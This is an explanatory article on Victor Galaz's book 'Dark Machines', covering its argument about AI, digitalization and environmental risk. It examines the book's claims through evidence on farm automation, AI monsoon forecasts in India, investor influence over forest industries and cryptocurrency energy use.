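# Victor Galaz's "Dark Machines": AI, digitalization and automation on a living planet

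## What the book argues and how it is organised

*Dark Machines* is a book by the political scientist Victor Galaz about how artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technologies affect the natural world and the societies that depend on it. Routledge published it on 16 December 2024, with a 2025 copyright date, under the full title *Dark Machines: How Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Automation is Changing our Living Planet*. Galaz argues that these technologies, as companies now develop them, are likely to increase the risks to life on Earth and concentrate power in few hands, even if some local applications are useful.

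Galaz works at Stockholm University's Stockholm Resilience Centre and is a programme director at the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, also in Stockholm. He studies "global connected risks", as he put it in *Dark Machines*, an interview with the podcast Cities 1.5. He has studied responses to pandemics, the risks of geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) and the links between finance and climate tipping points. His interest in digital systems dates from the mid-2000s, when he began to look at how the World Health Organisation used unofficial online sources, as he told the Goethe-Institut in *The Question Remains*. In 2015 he co-wrote *Biosphere Code*, a manifesto on algorithms and the environment, and he has led the Stockholm centre's research on AI since 2020.

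Galaz wrote the book because he was dissatisfied with the debate about AI and sustainability. He told the Beijer Institute in *New book* (2025) that discussions were "highly simplistic", lacked a view of whole systems, overlooked power and politics, and left out the living planet. The book is mainly for students and researchers, and Galaz wants sustainability scientists in particular to treat AI as an industry and a political force as well as a research method.

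In Galaz's field, the biosphere is all living things on Earth and the ecosystems they form, on which human societies depend. *Explaining core concepts* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2015) defines resilience as the capacity of a system, such as a person, a forest, a city or an economy, to "deal with change and continue to ...". A shock may even prompt the system's renewal. Resilience can conflict with efficiency. A farm that grows a single high-yielding crop may outproduce a mixed farm for years and then lose everything to one pest.

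Galaz uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk that a disruption spreads through connected people, machines and ecosystems. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale threats to entire societies or economies, so its test is the size of the harm rather than how the harm spreads. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers, follows the Act. Galaz does not keep strictly to his own definition. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) lists cascading failures and the trade-off between efficiency and resilience, which fit it well. But the paper also lists unequal access to AI's benefits, and biased algorithms that cause "allocative harms", meaning that a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities from some people. These are serious injustices, though it is less obvious that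 they spread from one system to another.

### Why "dark machines"

Galaz chose a wider term than AI because people seldom encounter an AI system on its own. He defines AI loosely as machines that do things we normally associate with human intelligence. In his example from Cities 1.5, a mobile phone combines AI models with simpler algorithms and a digital interface, and some services add a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that many computers maintain together. People use these technologies in combination, and their effects on the world also come from the combination.

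The word "dark" in the title has several sources. One is the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. Much of modern AI consists of neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting very large numbers of internal values. Engineers can inspect those values and still find it difficult to explain why a network reached a given decision. Another source is commercial secrecy, as companies do not disclose how their systems operate. Galaz also had in mind the research on "dark patterns", web pages and digital services designed to nudge people into using them in ways that raise the company's profit but harm the users' wellbeing. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a telephone call to cancel.

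These are different problems. The opacity of neural networks is a scientific difficulty that no law can remove, but a disclosure law could end much company secrecy. Dark patterns are visible to everyone on the page, and the problem is that they work against the user. So "dark" means both hard to see into and at odds with the user's interests, and a system can be one without being the other. Cryptocurrency, which Galaz counts among the dark machines, does not fit either meaning well. Bitcoin's code is public, and Galaz describes the consensus algorithm behind a blockchain (the procedure by which its computers agree on the record) as simple. He objects to it because it consumes a lot of energy.

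Galaz also uses the term to respond to the slogans "AI for Good" and "AI for the Planet", labels for projects and campaigns that apply AI to social or environmental problems. He found the conversation around them "quite naive".

### The argument about incentives

Galaz opposes the belief that progress in AI and action on the environment will naturally reinforce each other. According to the publisher's description of the book, technology companies, think-tanks and policy-makers promote versions of this belief, and the case for it is better than its slogans suggest. Much environmental work consists of prediction and control, such as forecasting when the wind will drop or detecting which building is wasting heat and where a forest is thinning. Machine learning can do much of this faster and more cheaply than people can. Saving energy also saves money, so companies have a reason to adopt these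 tools even if no law requires it. On this view, the pursuit of profit also serves the planet, and the sensible policy is to let companies develop and use the technology freely.

Despite his book's title, Galaz accepts that AI can help with environmental problems. The Nobel Prize Museum's *When AI meets the climate crisis*, which announced a lecture he based on the then unpublished book, refers to "completely new opportunities" for tackling climate change. In November 2025 he co-edited *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, a report by more than 30 experts. According to Stockholm University's announcement, they concluded that responsible use of AI in sustainability research and governance is an opportunity the world must not miss. But Galaz said in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New AI science collaboration* (2025) that people have to work at spreading the good uses, because "this will not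 happen by itself".

Galaz gave his fullest explanation to Cities 1.5, beginning with who is "at the driver's seat". A few very large technology companies, nearly all in the Global North (the world's richer countries), lead the development of AI. The biggest models need so much computing power and skill that hardly anyone else can build them, and the economic gains go to the same few places. Researchers who want to use AI for sustainability struggle to pay for computing and, in his words, are "behind all the time".

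Galaz then turns to incentives, arguing that companies innovate where they see room to grow and that their expectations of growth determine which kinds of AI are developed. He does not accuse them of malice. When the podcast's host, the former Toronto mayor David Miller, suggested that the financial success of the big technology companies ultimately drove development, Galaz agreed and added that this is "just how economies work".

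Galaz predicts a mixed outcome. AI will have some useful local applications, such as better monitoring of biodiversity in some places, smoother traffic in a city and lower energy use in a few buildings. On a much larger scale, oil and gas companies will use AI and cloud services to increase their profits and extract more fuel. The AI industry will itself use more energy, water and land as companies race to build bigger models. Misinformation will spread further because synthetic text and images cost so little to produce, and predictive systems in welfare and policing will continue to harm women and minorities.

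Most of the burden falls on people who had no part in the decision. Galaz mentions those whom climate change will hurt, the workers who do the hard labour of labelling data, and the people whom biased systems misjudge. He also includes academics who study and try to counter online misinformation, partly in their free time. Miller called the situation "vaguely analogous" to the fossil fuel industry, which grows rich while others live with the pollution, and Galaz thought the analogy was closer than that.

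The oil and gas example is the strongest challenge to the optimistic view because it applies even if AI does make industries more efficient, as optimists expect. Efficiency helps whichever business uses it, so the methods that help a grid operator waste less electricity can also help an oil company extract more oil. AI serves both profit and the planet only where saving money also spares nature, and nothing in the technology guarantees that it will.

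None of these risks requires machines to pursue goals of their own. Galaz worries about systems that do roughly what their owners want. An algorithm that keeps a cryptocurrency's accounts, for example, has no aims and hardly any intelligence, but it still uses electricity. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI instead concerns systems that escape human control, and the 2024 taxonomy includes loss of control alongside environmental harm and discrimination. Galaz told the McGill Reporter in *Ensuring AI plays a positive role in climate action* that AI is "not a magical technological force outside of our control". He said it was an open question, and a political choice, whether AI speeds up environmental damage or supports a just transition.

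The argument is therefore a conditional forecast that the harms will outgrow the benefits if the incentives stay as they are. Two parts of it are weaker than the rest. First, the conclusion depends on large, diffuse losses outweighing small, local gains, but in the interview Galaz asserts this without measuring either, and says at that point, "I know this sounds vague." Second, the incentives of technology companies do not account for every harm on his list. Public agencies adopted predictive systems for welfare and policing to save labour, so in those cases the buyer's motives matter as much as the seller's, and changing what technology companies find profitable might do little to fix the problem.

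### The ten chapters

Descriptions of the book's contents come from the publisher, Galaz's interviews, and a fairly long blog post by Daniel Pargman; none of these is an academic review. Pargman, an associate professor of media technology at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, moderated a public conversation with Galaz for the research centre Digital Futures (2025) and published his post that same week. Galaz made the case about incentives in conversation, and the book's version may well be fuller and better documented. The chapter titles below are the publisher's. Neither Galaz nor Pargman goes through the middle chapters one by one, so for chapters 2 to 8 the match between title and topic is an inference, though mostly an easy one.

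1. "Introduction to Dark Machines" presents the concept that gives the book its name.
2. "A forever changing planet" fits what Pargman (2025), in *Sustainability and AI*, describes as the book's starting point, the poor and worsening state of the planet.
3. "Seeing the world through the eyes of intelligent machines" probably deals with environmental monitoring, and with the often misguided hope that more precise data will by itself change things for the better.
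4. "Automating our living planet" is the likeliest place for Galaz's short case study of digital farming, a technology that he thinks favours very large farms with a single crop.
5. "Capital, intelligent machines and sustainability" is about the ways in which capital and financial markets shape the planet.
6. "Behind the crypto-hype" takes up cryptocurrencies and blockchains, including attempts to put carbon offsets on a blockchain.
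7. "Machine intelligent misinformation" concerns false and misleading information and the systems that help it spread.
8. "Nature, emotions and machines" covers the collection of data about what people feel.
9. "Algorithmic resistance for the planet" discusses social and technical action that challenges how companies build digital systems and whom those systems serve.
10. "Towards planetary responsible AI" outlines Galaz's extension of "responsible AI" to climate and environmental effects. Somewhere in the book he also proposes a tax on computing.

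Galaz explains the eighth topic's place in a book about the biosphere by saying that digital technologies are spreading both "broad", into every sector of the economy, and "deep", into people's emotions. "Emotion AI", which he calls extremely controversial, is the field that gathers data about feelings and builds predictive models from them. His example in the book is the change on social media from a simple like button to a carefully designed set of reactions such as love, anger and sadness. The change gave users the better way they wanted to respond to their friends' posts, and it gave the company a record of what moves each of them. Miller compared this to an experiment on people who had never given informed consent. Galaz answered that a company would point to the terms of use, but that most users probably do not know how it collects, uses and sells their emotional data.

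### How wide the subject should be

Pargman liked the priorities of *Dark Machines*, which he calls a "sustainability-first book about AI", in contrast to cheerful books that begin with the technology and look for environmental problems it might solve. He shares Galaz's low opinion of "AI for Good", which he thinks borders on greenwashing. He also reports that everything before the last two chapters is a long list of problems, and that the public conversation was mostly gloomy, with some really nice examples of beneficial AI but many more of AI serving unsustainable goals.

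A sympathetic reader criticises the definition of AI as "broad and fuzzy" and would have called the subject "computing (including AI)". He works on sustainability himself and had once tried to book Galaz as a conference speaker, which gives his objection some extra weight.

Before the book appeared, Galaz told the McGill Reporter that the term "dark machines" captures how machine intelligence, hardware, digitalisation and people interact, which "AI" alone does not. A year after publication, the Institute for Futures Studies introduced his talk *AI and Climate Change* (2025) by summarising his related complaint that the debate over AI's energy, water and carbon footprint, though important, had left out the technology's wider effects and so made it harder to govern.

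This is a good reason for studying digital systems together, but it answers only half of Pargman's objection. The cover text does not keep to the wider term. It warns that "AI" may speed up the loss of resilience, and a reader could easily conclude that cryptocurrency's electricity use is evidence about AI. The breadth also creates a practical problem, because a finding or remedy for one kind of system may not apply to another. The energy use of a blockchain, for example, does not show whether a crop-forecasting model will harm small farmers. Galaz's general claim therefore needs support case by case, and his first example is farming.

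## Automation in farming, forestry, fisheries and environmental monitoring

*Dark Machines* describes how some governments and technology companies want to use sensors and predictive models to grow more food for a rising population with limited resources. Galaz told Cities 1.5 that the problem is who can afford these tools. They are profitable on very large farms, preferably ones that grow a single crop, because automating labour makes most sense there. A policy meant to feed more people may therefore lead to bigger farms and simpler landscapes, with less room for small family farms and perhaps for migrant workers. Galaz had already linked large-scale automation to "simpler ecosystems" in an earlier set of slides, *Nature & Machines*.

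### Fixed costs and farm size

The economic step depends on fixed costs, which a farmer pays however much land the system covers. For a farm of A hectares, with a fixed cost of F dollars a year and a running cost of v dollars per hectare, the yearly cost per hectare is F/A + v. In an invented example, a system has a fixed cost of $10,000 a year and a running cost of $5 per hectare, and saves $25 per hectare in labour, seed and fertiliser.

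| Illustration, per hectare and year | 50-hectare farm | 1,000-hectare farm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $200 | $10 |
| Running cost | $5 | $5 |
| Total cost | $205 | $15 |
| Saving | $25 | $25 |
| Net result | −$180 | +$10 |

The system breaks even at 500 hectares. Below that size a farmer loses money on it, however skilfully he or she uses it.

The step from large farms to single crops also assumes that each crop needs its own system. If the 1,000-hectare farm grew four crops and each required a separate $10,000 system, the total cost would rise to $45 per hectare, and the farmer would do better to drop some crops or do without the technology. That assumption may hold for a robot that picks only strawberries, but it holds much less well for a self-steering tractor, which can work in wheat one month and beans the next.

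Small farms can also share equipment. If twenty farms of 50 hectares bought one system together, they would pay $15 per hectare, the same as the large farm. *Factors Influencing Farmers' Motivation to Adopt Smart Farm Technology in South Korea* (2025) cites earlier European research in which farmers cooperated over precision machinery, and attributes the appeal to the shared cost. The disadvantage of small farms therefore comes from both their acreage and how farmers own equipment, although sharing is harder when everyone needs the machine in the same dry week.

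### What American farms have adopted

In the United States, adoption follows the pattern Galaz describes. *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lim, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) uses a national survey of about 14,700 farms for 2023. That year, 9% of small crop farms, 52% of midsize ones and 70% of large ones used satellite guidance to steer tractors and harvesters. The shares using variable-rate technology, which changes the dose of seed, fertiliser or pesticide as the machine crosses a field, were 5%, 32% and 45%. Small farms here have a yearly revenue below $350,000, and large ones at least $1 million.

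Some of this gap has little to do with the price of machines, because many of the "small farms" belong to people who have retired or whose main job is elsewhere, and who have less reason to invest. Satellite steering is also a fairly simple kind of automation, so its use is weak evidence about AI. The bigger problem is that a one-year survey can show that large farms buy the technology, but not that the technology makes farms larger, as Galaz's argument requires.

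McFadden and Raff (2026), in *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, came closer to measuring an effect. They used five surveys of dairy farms between 2000 and 2021 and adjusted for hidden differences between adopters and non-adopters of the technology. Farms that combined at least two classes of precision technology had net returns 13% higher than farms without them, and milking robots brought a gain of the same size. Farms that adopted complex combinations were larger on average. American dairy farms have also become fewer and bigger over the years. Extra profit might help the larger farms buy out their neighbours, but this remains a prediction because McFadden and Raff estimated only profits.

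Their results on "box" robots, which milk cows one at a time in a stall, fit Galaz's case less well. The largest group of adopters had herds of only 50 to 149 cows. This shows that fairly small dairies can adopt the technology, though not that they do so at the highest rate, since there may simply be many of them. A likely reason is that each robot can milk only a limited number of cows, so a bigger herd needs more robots, and the cost per cow falls less with size than the cost per hectare does in the table above.

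Labour savings are better documented than job losses. Lim and colleagues report that half of the farms with automatic steering and 77% of those with milking robots gave saving labour time as a reason for adopting them. McFadden and Raff found that adopters spent less on both paid and unpaid labour. A large dairy may hire fewer workers as a result, while on a small dairy, where the unpaid labour is the family's own, a robot may spare them from getting up at four to milk.

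There is less evidence on input use. Spending less on purchased inputs was a motive for 62% of the farms with variable-rate technology, and improving soils or reducing environmental impact was a motive for 36%. These figures don't measure how much fertiliser or pesticide the technology saved.

### The companies and their data

The farming case builds on *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), also issued as a Beijer Institute discussion paper. To map the companies that sell these technologies, the team ran about 2,000 web searches between July 2018 and February 2020, read industry reports, and narrowed 424 organisations down to 339 companies. Of these, 275 worked in farming, 11 in forestry and 53 in aquaculture and other marine industries. The team found funding data for 177 of the companies. Because the searches were in English, the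 list may miss companies in other parts of the world. It also does not include how many farmers, foresters or fishers use the products.

The team first sent every company a survey, but only 23 completed it. Only 46 of the companies, or 14%, had published anything on their data principles, policies or practices. For 44 of them, this was a privacy policy on personal data, from which a farmer would not necessarily learn who owns the data on the farm's soil and harvests. A company with nothing on its website may not be misusing data, but a farmer often cannot find out.

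One of the five risks the paper identifies is unequal access and benefits. Small farmers often lack the data, phones and money that digital farming requires, and Galaz and colleagues add that equal access might not be enough. Suppliers of seed and machinery are becoming data companies. A supplier that knows a farm's yields and costs could set prices according to what that farmer can pay, or tie the farmer into an unfavourable contract. The paper extends the concern to small-scale fisheries, which employ some 37 million people, and to small forestry businesses, which employ about 41 million. It also cites critics who think agencies such as the World Bank overrate the need for bigger harvests and neglect the poverty that keeps people from buying food.

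The other risks Galaz and colleagues discuss are biased algorithms, cascading failures, misinformation, and the trade-off between efficiency and resilience. They call many of these risks tentative and difficult to quantify.

### Bias in the field and the forest

Training data bias is one of three ways the paper describes in which a model may mislead its users. It arises when a model learns from poor or unbalanced data. A crop model trained on data from few small farms may give bad advice to their owners, who have little to fall back on if a harvest fails. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, found large gaps between countries in a review of more than 8,500 studies of AI in the sustainability sciences. They counted how often each country appeared as a subject or as the base of a first or second author. The United States appeared 2,548 times and China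 2,286 times. Niger, whose population may double by 2054, did not appear.

Transfer context bias arises when people take a model that works in one place and use it in another. The paper's example is a set of models for monitoring forests and estimating how much carbon they absorb, built in Australia and then used in Indonesia. The relationship between what an instrument can observe, such as tree cover, and the carbon on the ground may differ between the two countries' forests, so a model can be accurate in Australia and wrong in Indonesia even if its code has no errors. If payments for protecting a forest depend on the estimate, a community could lose money it has earned, which would be an allocative harm. The paper reports that the models' use in Indonesia caused controversy, partly because of a "tentative" transfer bias, but gives no figure for the error or for anyone's losses. The same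 problem can occur over time, since a model trained on past conditions may fail when the climate changes.

Interpretation bias occurs when the model is sound but the user draws the wrong conclusion from it. According to Galaz and colleagues, many farmers use precision technology to put more nitrogen on the poorest parts of their rain-fed fields, hoping to raise yields there. But a yield map does not show why yields are low, and if the plants lack water, the extra fertiliser is mostly wasted. Precision technology can therefore increase some farmers' use of inputs, even though others buy it to save on them.

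Most of the evidence that biased systems do harm comes from outside farming. Galaz told Cities 1.5 that the best-documented cases are in American and British policing and welfare allocation, and that the research is not his own. A policing model trained on arrest records, which partly reflect where officers chose to patrol, may direct officers back to the same streets. A welfare model trained on old investigations can likewise reproduce officials' past suspicions. The 2021 paper cites Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied software that helped choose American patients for extra care. The software used expected costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

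These studies establish that a model can treat people unfairly even if nobody intends it, but they do not show how often this happens on farms. A farmer can ignore an app, whereas a welfare office imposes its decision on the applicant. Applying findings from police work to agriculture is itself a transfer to a new context, so claims about unfair models in farming need evidence from farming.

### Connected farms and simpler ecosystems

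A fault can also spread through farms that each run well on their own. Galaz and colleagues borrow the idea of the "normal accident", a failure that grows out of the connections within a complex system. Suppose several hundred farms in one region use the same cloud service to time their irrigation, and a faulty update makes it register dry soil as wet. The pumps stay off on every farm during the same hot week, harvests fall across the region, and the mills that buy from it run short. If each farm timed its own irrigation, one farmer's mistake would damage only that farmer's harvest. An attacker could cause the same regional damage on purpose, since digital farms constantly send data to distant servers and act on what comes back.

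The irrigation failure is hypothetical, but the paper also gives a real example, the theft of farm software. In November 2019, US prosecutors charged a former employee of the seed company Monsanto with economic espionage after airport officials found copies of its "Nutrient Optimizer" software. The theft shows that such software is worth stealing, but it did not cause a failure that spread from one farm to another.

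The trade-off between efficiency and resilience has more scientific support. It applies to any production ecosystem, meaning one that people manage to yield goods, such as farmland, a planted forest or a fish farm. A farmer can fit more wheat in a field by removing a hedge or a strip of another crop. But the hedge shelters insects that pollinate plants and eat pests, and a variety of soil organisms breaks down dead matter into nutrients. Fertiliser and pesticide can make up for the loss of these insects and soil organisms in ordinary years, but when a drought or a new pest arrives, fewer species are left that can cope with it, and the ecosystem may shift into a poorer state that is hard to reverse. Ecologists have documented much of this in industrial farming, where high yields of a few crops have come with declines in biodiversity and flood protection.

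Galaz and colleagues expect that automation, because it is most profitable on large farms, will give owners a reason to simplify the land further, and that knowledge local farmers have built up over generations will be lost. Neither of the American studies measured crop diversity or resilience. Much also depends on what people set the software to maximise. A model that counts only this year's wheat will recommend removing the hedge, but a farmer or a regulator could make it count pollinators and bad years too. Someone would have to pay for that, because the market pays farmers for their wheat.

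### Forecasts and monitoring as shared services

The cost argument is weaker when many people can use one system. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues describe a US government service that predicts outbreaks of harmful algae in the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Erie from water temperature, nutrients, salinity, wind and satellite readings. Fisheries managers and health officials use such warnings. NASA's NeMO-Net project trained a neural network to map the extent and health of coral reefs from satellite and aircraft images. A small fishing community can benefit from either system without owning a satellite, although the maps help protect reefs only if someone acts on them.

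Galaz accepts that farming could benefit in a similar way. He told Cities 1.5 that he knows of many projects in which people build AI with local farmers, use open data and platforms, and support what the farmers want to do with their land. He said these farmers "become empowered through technology". His doubt is about scale, because such projects are small compared with the mergers between big agricultural and big technology companies, some of which have government support.

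India's agriculture ministry worked on a much larger scale in 2025, sending 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start. The date matters because a farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. The national weather service already predicted when the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor guide to when the rain begins elsewhere.

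Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI weather models for the programme. In the core monsoon region, most models predicted the start of the rains up to 15 days ahead with errors about two days smaller than those of the historical average. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average. The researchers checked the models against Indian rain gauges, in some tests using data from 1965–1978, which predates the models' training data. Local checks like these are the obvious protection against transfer bias.

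The forecasts also had to improve on what farmers already knew. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give the example of an area where the rains have not come by 26 June. A fixed historical average puts the chance that they will start in the following week at only 9%, because in most years they have started by then. Farmers can see that the rains have not started, and leaving out the dates that have passed raises the chance to 42%. At longer lead times the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple statistical method, so the team blended the two. One week ahead, the blend improved on the statistical method by about 15% on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted to four weeks.

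The messages gave probabilities and left the decision to the farmer. A family with a second income might sow despite a 30% risk of a false start that would lead a family living off one field to wait. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes how the organisation designed the messages and tested them with farmers. This involved farmers less than building the system with them would have, and a ministry ran the programme from the top. The season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the south early and then stalled for almost three weeks, a pause that the forecasts captured.

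Telephone surveys in two states found that 31–52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions, IANS reported in *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. They mostly changed how they prepared their land and when they sowed. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test than harvests, because a cautious farmer may sensibly choose drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. This is fair if the farmers understood the forecast. But a survey taken afterwards cannot show what they would have done without the messages, and it does not establish whether they ended up with more food or money.

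The programme is still a counterexample to the claim that AI in farming favours large farms. Like the equipment in the table, the forecasts are expensive to develop and cheap to extend, but the developers and the ministry paid the fixed cost, and a farmer needed only a phone. *AI and the Economy* (2026) warns that this cost structure favours large suppliers and leads to concentration. Control could therefore move from the farm to whoever provides the forecast. In this case, however, both AI models in the blend, one from Google and one from the European weather centre, were open for others to run, and they need far less computing power than conventional weather models.

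Forecasting rain for a region is also easier than giving advice for a particular field. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (2026), which is about India, finds that AI is most reliable for large-scale monitoring and less reliable for continuous instructions for varied individual plots. It recommends keeping advice to farmers limited and easy to interpret.

India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon forecast model in May 2026 (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). It issues local forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, with an error of around four days, according to Outlook Business. That season the rains were late and erratic. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth 2026) describes smallholders who still had weak local advice and little irrigation. Better forecasts can improve the advice, but a farmer who learns that the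 rain will be late and has no other water can do little except wait or plant a different crop.

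## Finance, cryptocurrency and climate misinformation

*Dark Machines* also covers financial markets, cryptocurrencies and social media, which affect the land indirectly by moving money or attention. The chain of causes is longer than for tractors and irrigation pumps, which act on the land directly, and it is harder to tell how much of the harm comes from the technology.

### Who owns the companies in the forest

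A company that clears land for cattle can borrow from a bank, sell bonds or issue shares. A lender is owed fixed repayments and can write environmental conditions into the contract. A shareholder can vote on the company's strategy and who runs it. Investors who buy existing shares on a stock exchange pay the previous owner rather than the company, but they also get a vote.

Galaz, Crona and colleagues (2018), in *Finance and the Earth system*, asked whether a small group of investors holds such votes in companies that affect "tipping elements", parts of the Earth system that may change abruptly once pressure on them passes a threshold. They studied two, the Amazon rainforest and the boreal forests of Canada and Russia. Enough deforestation could turn parts of the Amazon into savannah, and the boreal forests influence the climate partly through how much sunlight the land reflects. The team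 identified beef and soy in Brazil, and wood, pulp and paper in the boreal forests, as the industries that do most to change the land. They then picked the largest companies in each industry, 29 in all, and looked up their shareholders in Orbis, a database of company ownership.

Sixteen investors held shares in every region and industry. BlackRock, Vanguard and the Norwegian state fund each had stakes in 18 of the 29 companies. The table counts the companies in which the investors' combined holding passed 10%, which the team took as a sign of considerable influence. The "Big Three" are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of funds that track a market index.

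| Forest | Companies studied | Big Three above 10% | All 16 investors above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Boreal, Canada | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| Boreal, Russia | 5 | 3 | 3 |

These figures show potential influence. Galaz and colleagues did not measure whether any investor's vote reduced or increased deforestation, and because they chose companies by market share, the list includes some with policies against deforestation. They had no shareholder data for seven of the 29 companies. They also had little data on bank lending, which matters most for Brazilian beef, where debt made up 74% of the companies' capital, compared with an average of 40% for food processors in emerging markets.

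The investors also have little reason to use their votes. BlackRock's holdings in these companies came to about $8 billion, or 0.16% of the $5.1 trillion it managed. (The paper puts the share below 0.01%, apparently by mistake.) Pressing a company to change costs an investor money, but all the other shareholders share the benefit. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the Big Three tended to vote against environmental and social proposals from activist shareholders. The Stockholm Resilience Centre (2022) projected that, on current trends, the three investors' share of votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500 could grow to over 34% by 2028.

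Galaz later applied the same approach to disease. A study he led found that several of the same investors had put money into companies that operate where new infections tend to pass from animals to people, according to GEDB, a research programme at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. *Financial system interactions with ecosystem tipping points*, Altiorem's summary of work by other researchers, reports that nearly three-quarters of the finance they traced in the Brazilian Amazon, and two-thirds of that in Indonesia's peatlands, was for general corporate purposes. Banks that lend on those terms may not know whether their loans are paying for new plantations.

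None of this requires AI. People invested in cattle and timber long before machine learning. Index funds, the most automated investors in the 2018 study, buy what is on a list. The research supports Galaz's view that capital shapes the biosphere, but it is not evidence about AI.

### Faster trading and automated analysis

In 2015 Galaz and four co-authors mapped algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives, which are contracts to trade a good such as wheat or cocoa at an agreed price in the future. In algorithmic trading, computer programs place orders with hardly any human involvement. The team found such trading in all the major markets of the United States, Europe and Asia, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Banking for ecologists* (2015) reports.

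High-frequency trading can affect farms through prices. American farmers often agree to sell grain in advance, and they and their buyers use the derivatives market as a guide to the price. IATP, an advocacy group on farm and trade policy, argues that high-frequency traders cause price surges with little relation to supply and demand, so that the market no longer helps farmers make these contracts. The effect on ecosystems is harder to establish. A landowner may clear more forest if soy stays expensive for a year, but can't respond that way to a jump that lasts half a second. Fast trading would have to shift prices for months to increase forest clearing. Galaz said in 2015 that concerns about large price swings "might be valid" but that the consequences for livelihoods and ecosystems needed much better analysis.

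Two years later he and the political scientist Jon Pierre described a different danger, summarised in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast* (2017). Financial markets connect more places and sectors than they used to, and programs trade on them faster than people can respond, so a failure might spread before a regulator can step in. This is systemic risk in Galaz's strict sense. Galaz and Pierre suggested more transparency, slower trading and looser connections between markets, and acknowledged that all of these had led to intense disputes. The danger is mainly to the financial system, and any damage to forests or fisheries would come later and indirectly.

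Automated analysis could also help investors who do care about forests. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models such as ClimateBERT and ChatReport, which check companies' sustainability reports for misleading claims. It adds that companies can use AI to write persuasive reports with little substance, and that hardly anyone has studied who uses the checking tools. Better information may also have little effect on an investor with 0.16% of its money at stake.

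### Why Bitcoin uses so much electricity

A cryptocurrency has no bank to keep its accounts, so the computers that share its ledger use a consensus algorithm to agree on each new entry. The algorithm has to stop one person from outvoting everyone else with a million fake computers, which Bitcoin does by making it expensive to take part.

Bitcoin uses a method called proof-of-work. Computers known as miners gather recent payments into a block, add a number, and run both through a standard scrambling function. The result must fall below a target, and nobody knows a shortcut to a number that works, so the miners guess. The first to succeed adds the block to the ledger and earns new coins, and the other computers can check the answer almost instantly. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a new block still appears roughly every ten minutes. If miners install twice as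 many machines, the puzzle becomes twice as hard, and the network handles no more payments than before.

Miners add machines as long as doing so is profitable, so their income largely determines how much electricity they use. Suppose they earn R coins a day at a price of P dollars each, spend a share s of that income on electricity, and pay c dollars per kilowatt-hour. They then use sRP/c kilowatt-hours a day. Bitcoin issues about 450 new coins a day. If each coin is worth $100,000 and miners spend half their income on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the network would use 450 million kilowatt-hours a day, or about 164 terawatt-hours a year. More efficient machines do not reduce this total if miners buy more of them in response.

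The assumed figures give a realistic result. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, around 0.5% of the world's electricity.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, cut its electricity consumption by more than 99.9% when it replaced proof-of-work with proof-of-stake in September 2022. Participants now put down a deposit in the network's own currency. The software picks one of them at random to propose each block, with better odds for larger deposits, and those who cheat can lose part of their deposit. A fake computer with no deposit has no vote, so nobody needs to use up electricity to keep it out.

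Galaz objects to blockchains because of their energy use. The objection holds for Bitcoin, but not for Ethereum, which had replaced proof-of-work, the cause of the high energy use, more than two years before he spoke to Cities 1.5. Bitcoin's users could in principle replace it too, although miners who have paid for specialised machines have a strong reason to object.

### Carbon credits as tokens

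A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project, such as a protected forest, has supposedly kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A registry issues each credit with a serial number. A buyer who wants to count the credit against its own emissions "retires" it so nobody can use it again. To put a credit on a blockchain, a company takes it out of circulation in the registry and creates a digital token with the same details. People can then trade the token until someone claims the offset and destroys the token.

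Supporters hope a public ledger will make prices visible and stop two buyers from claiming the same tonne. The book, as Pargman quotes it, calls this practice "blockchainification" and dismisses it as a terrible combination of two bad ideas.

Electricity use is no longer a strong objection to carbon-credit tokens, because they can run on a proof-of-stake network. A better objection is that a blockchain records who owns a credit but cannot check whether anyone would have cut down the forest without it. If a monitoring model overestimates the carbon in the trees, as a model built for another country's forests might, the error stays in the blockchain's record. Tokens can also create new confusion. Some companies made them from credits that had already been retired, until Verra, the largest registry, banned the practice in 2022 on the grounds that a retired credit is used up.

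### Feeds, bots and emotion data

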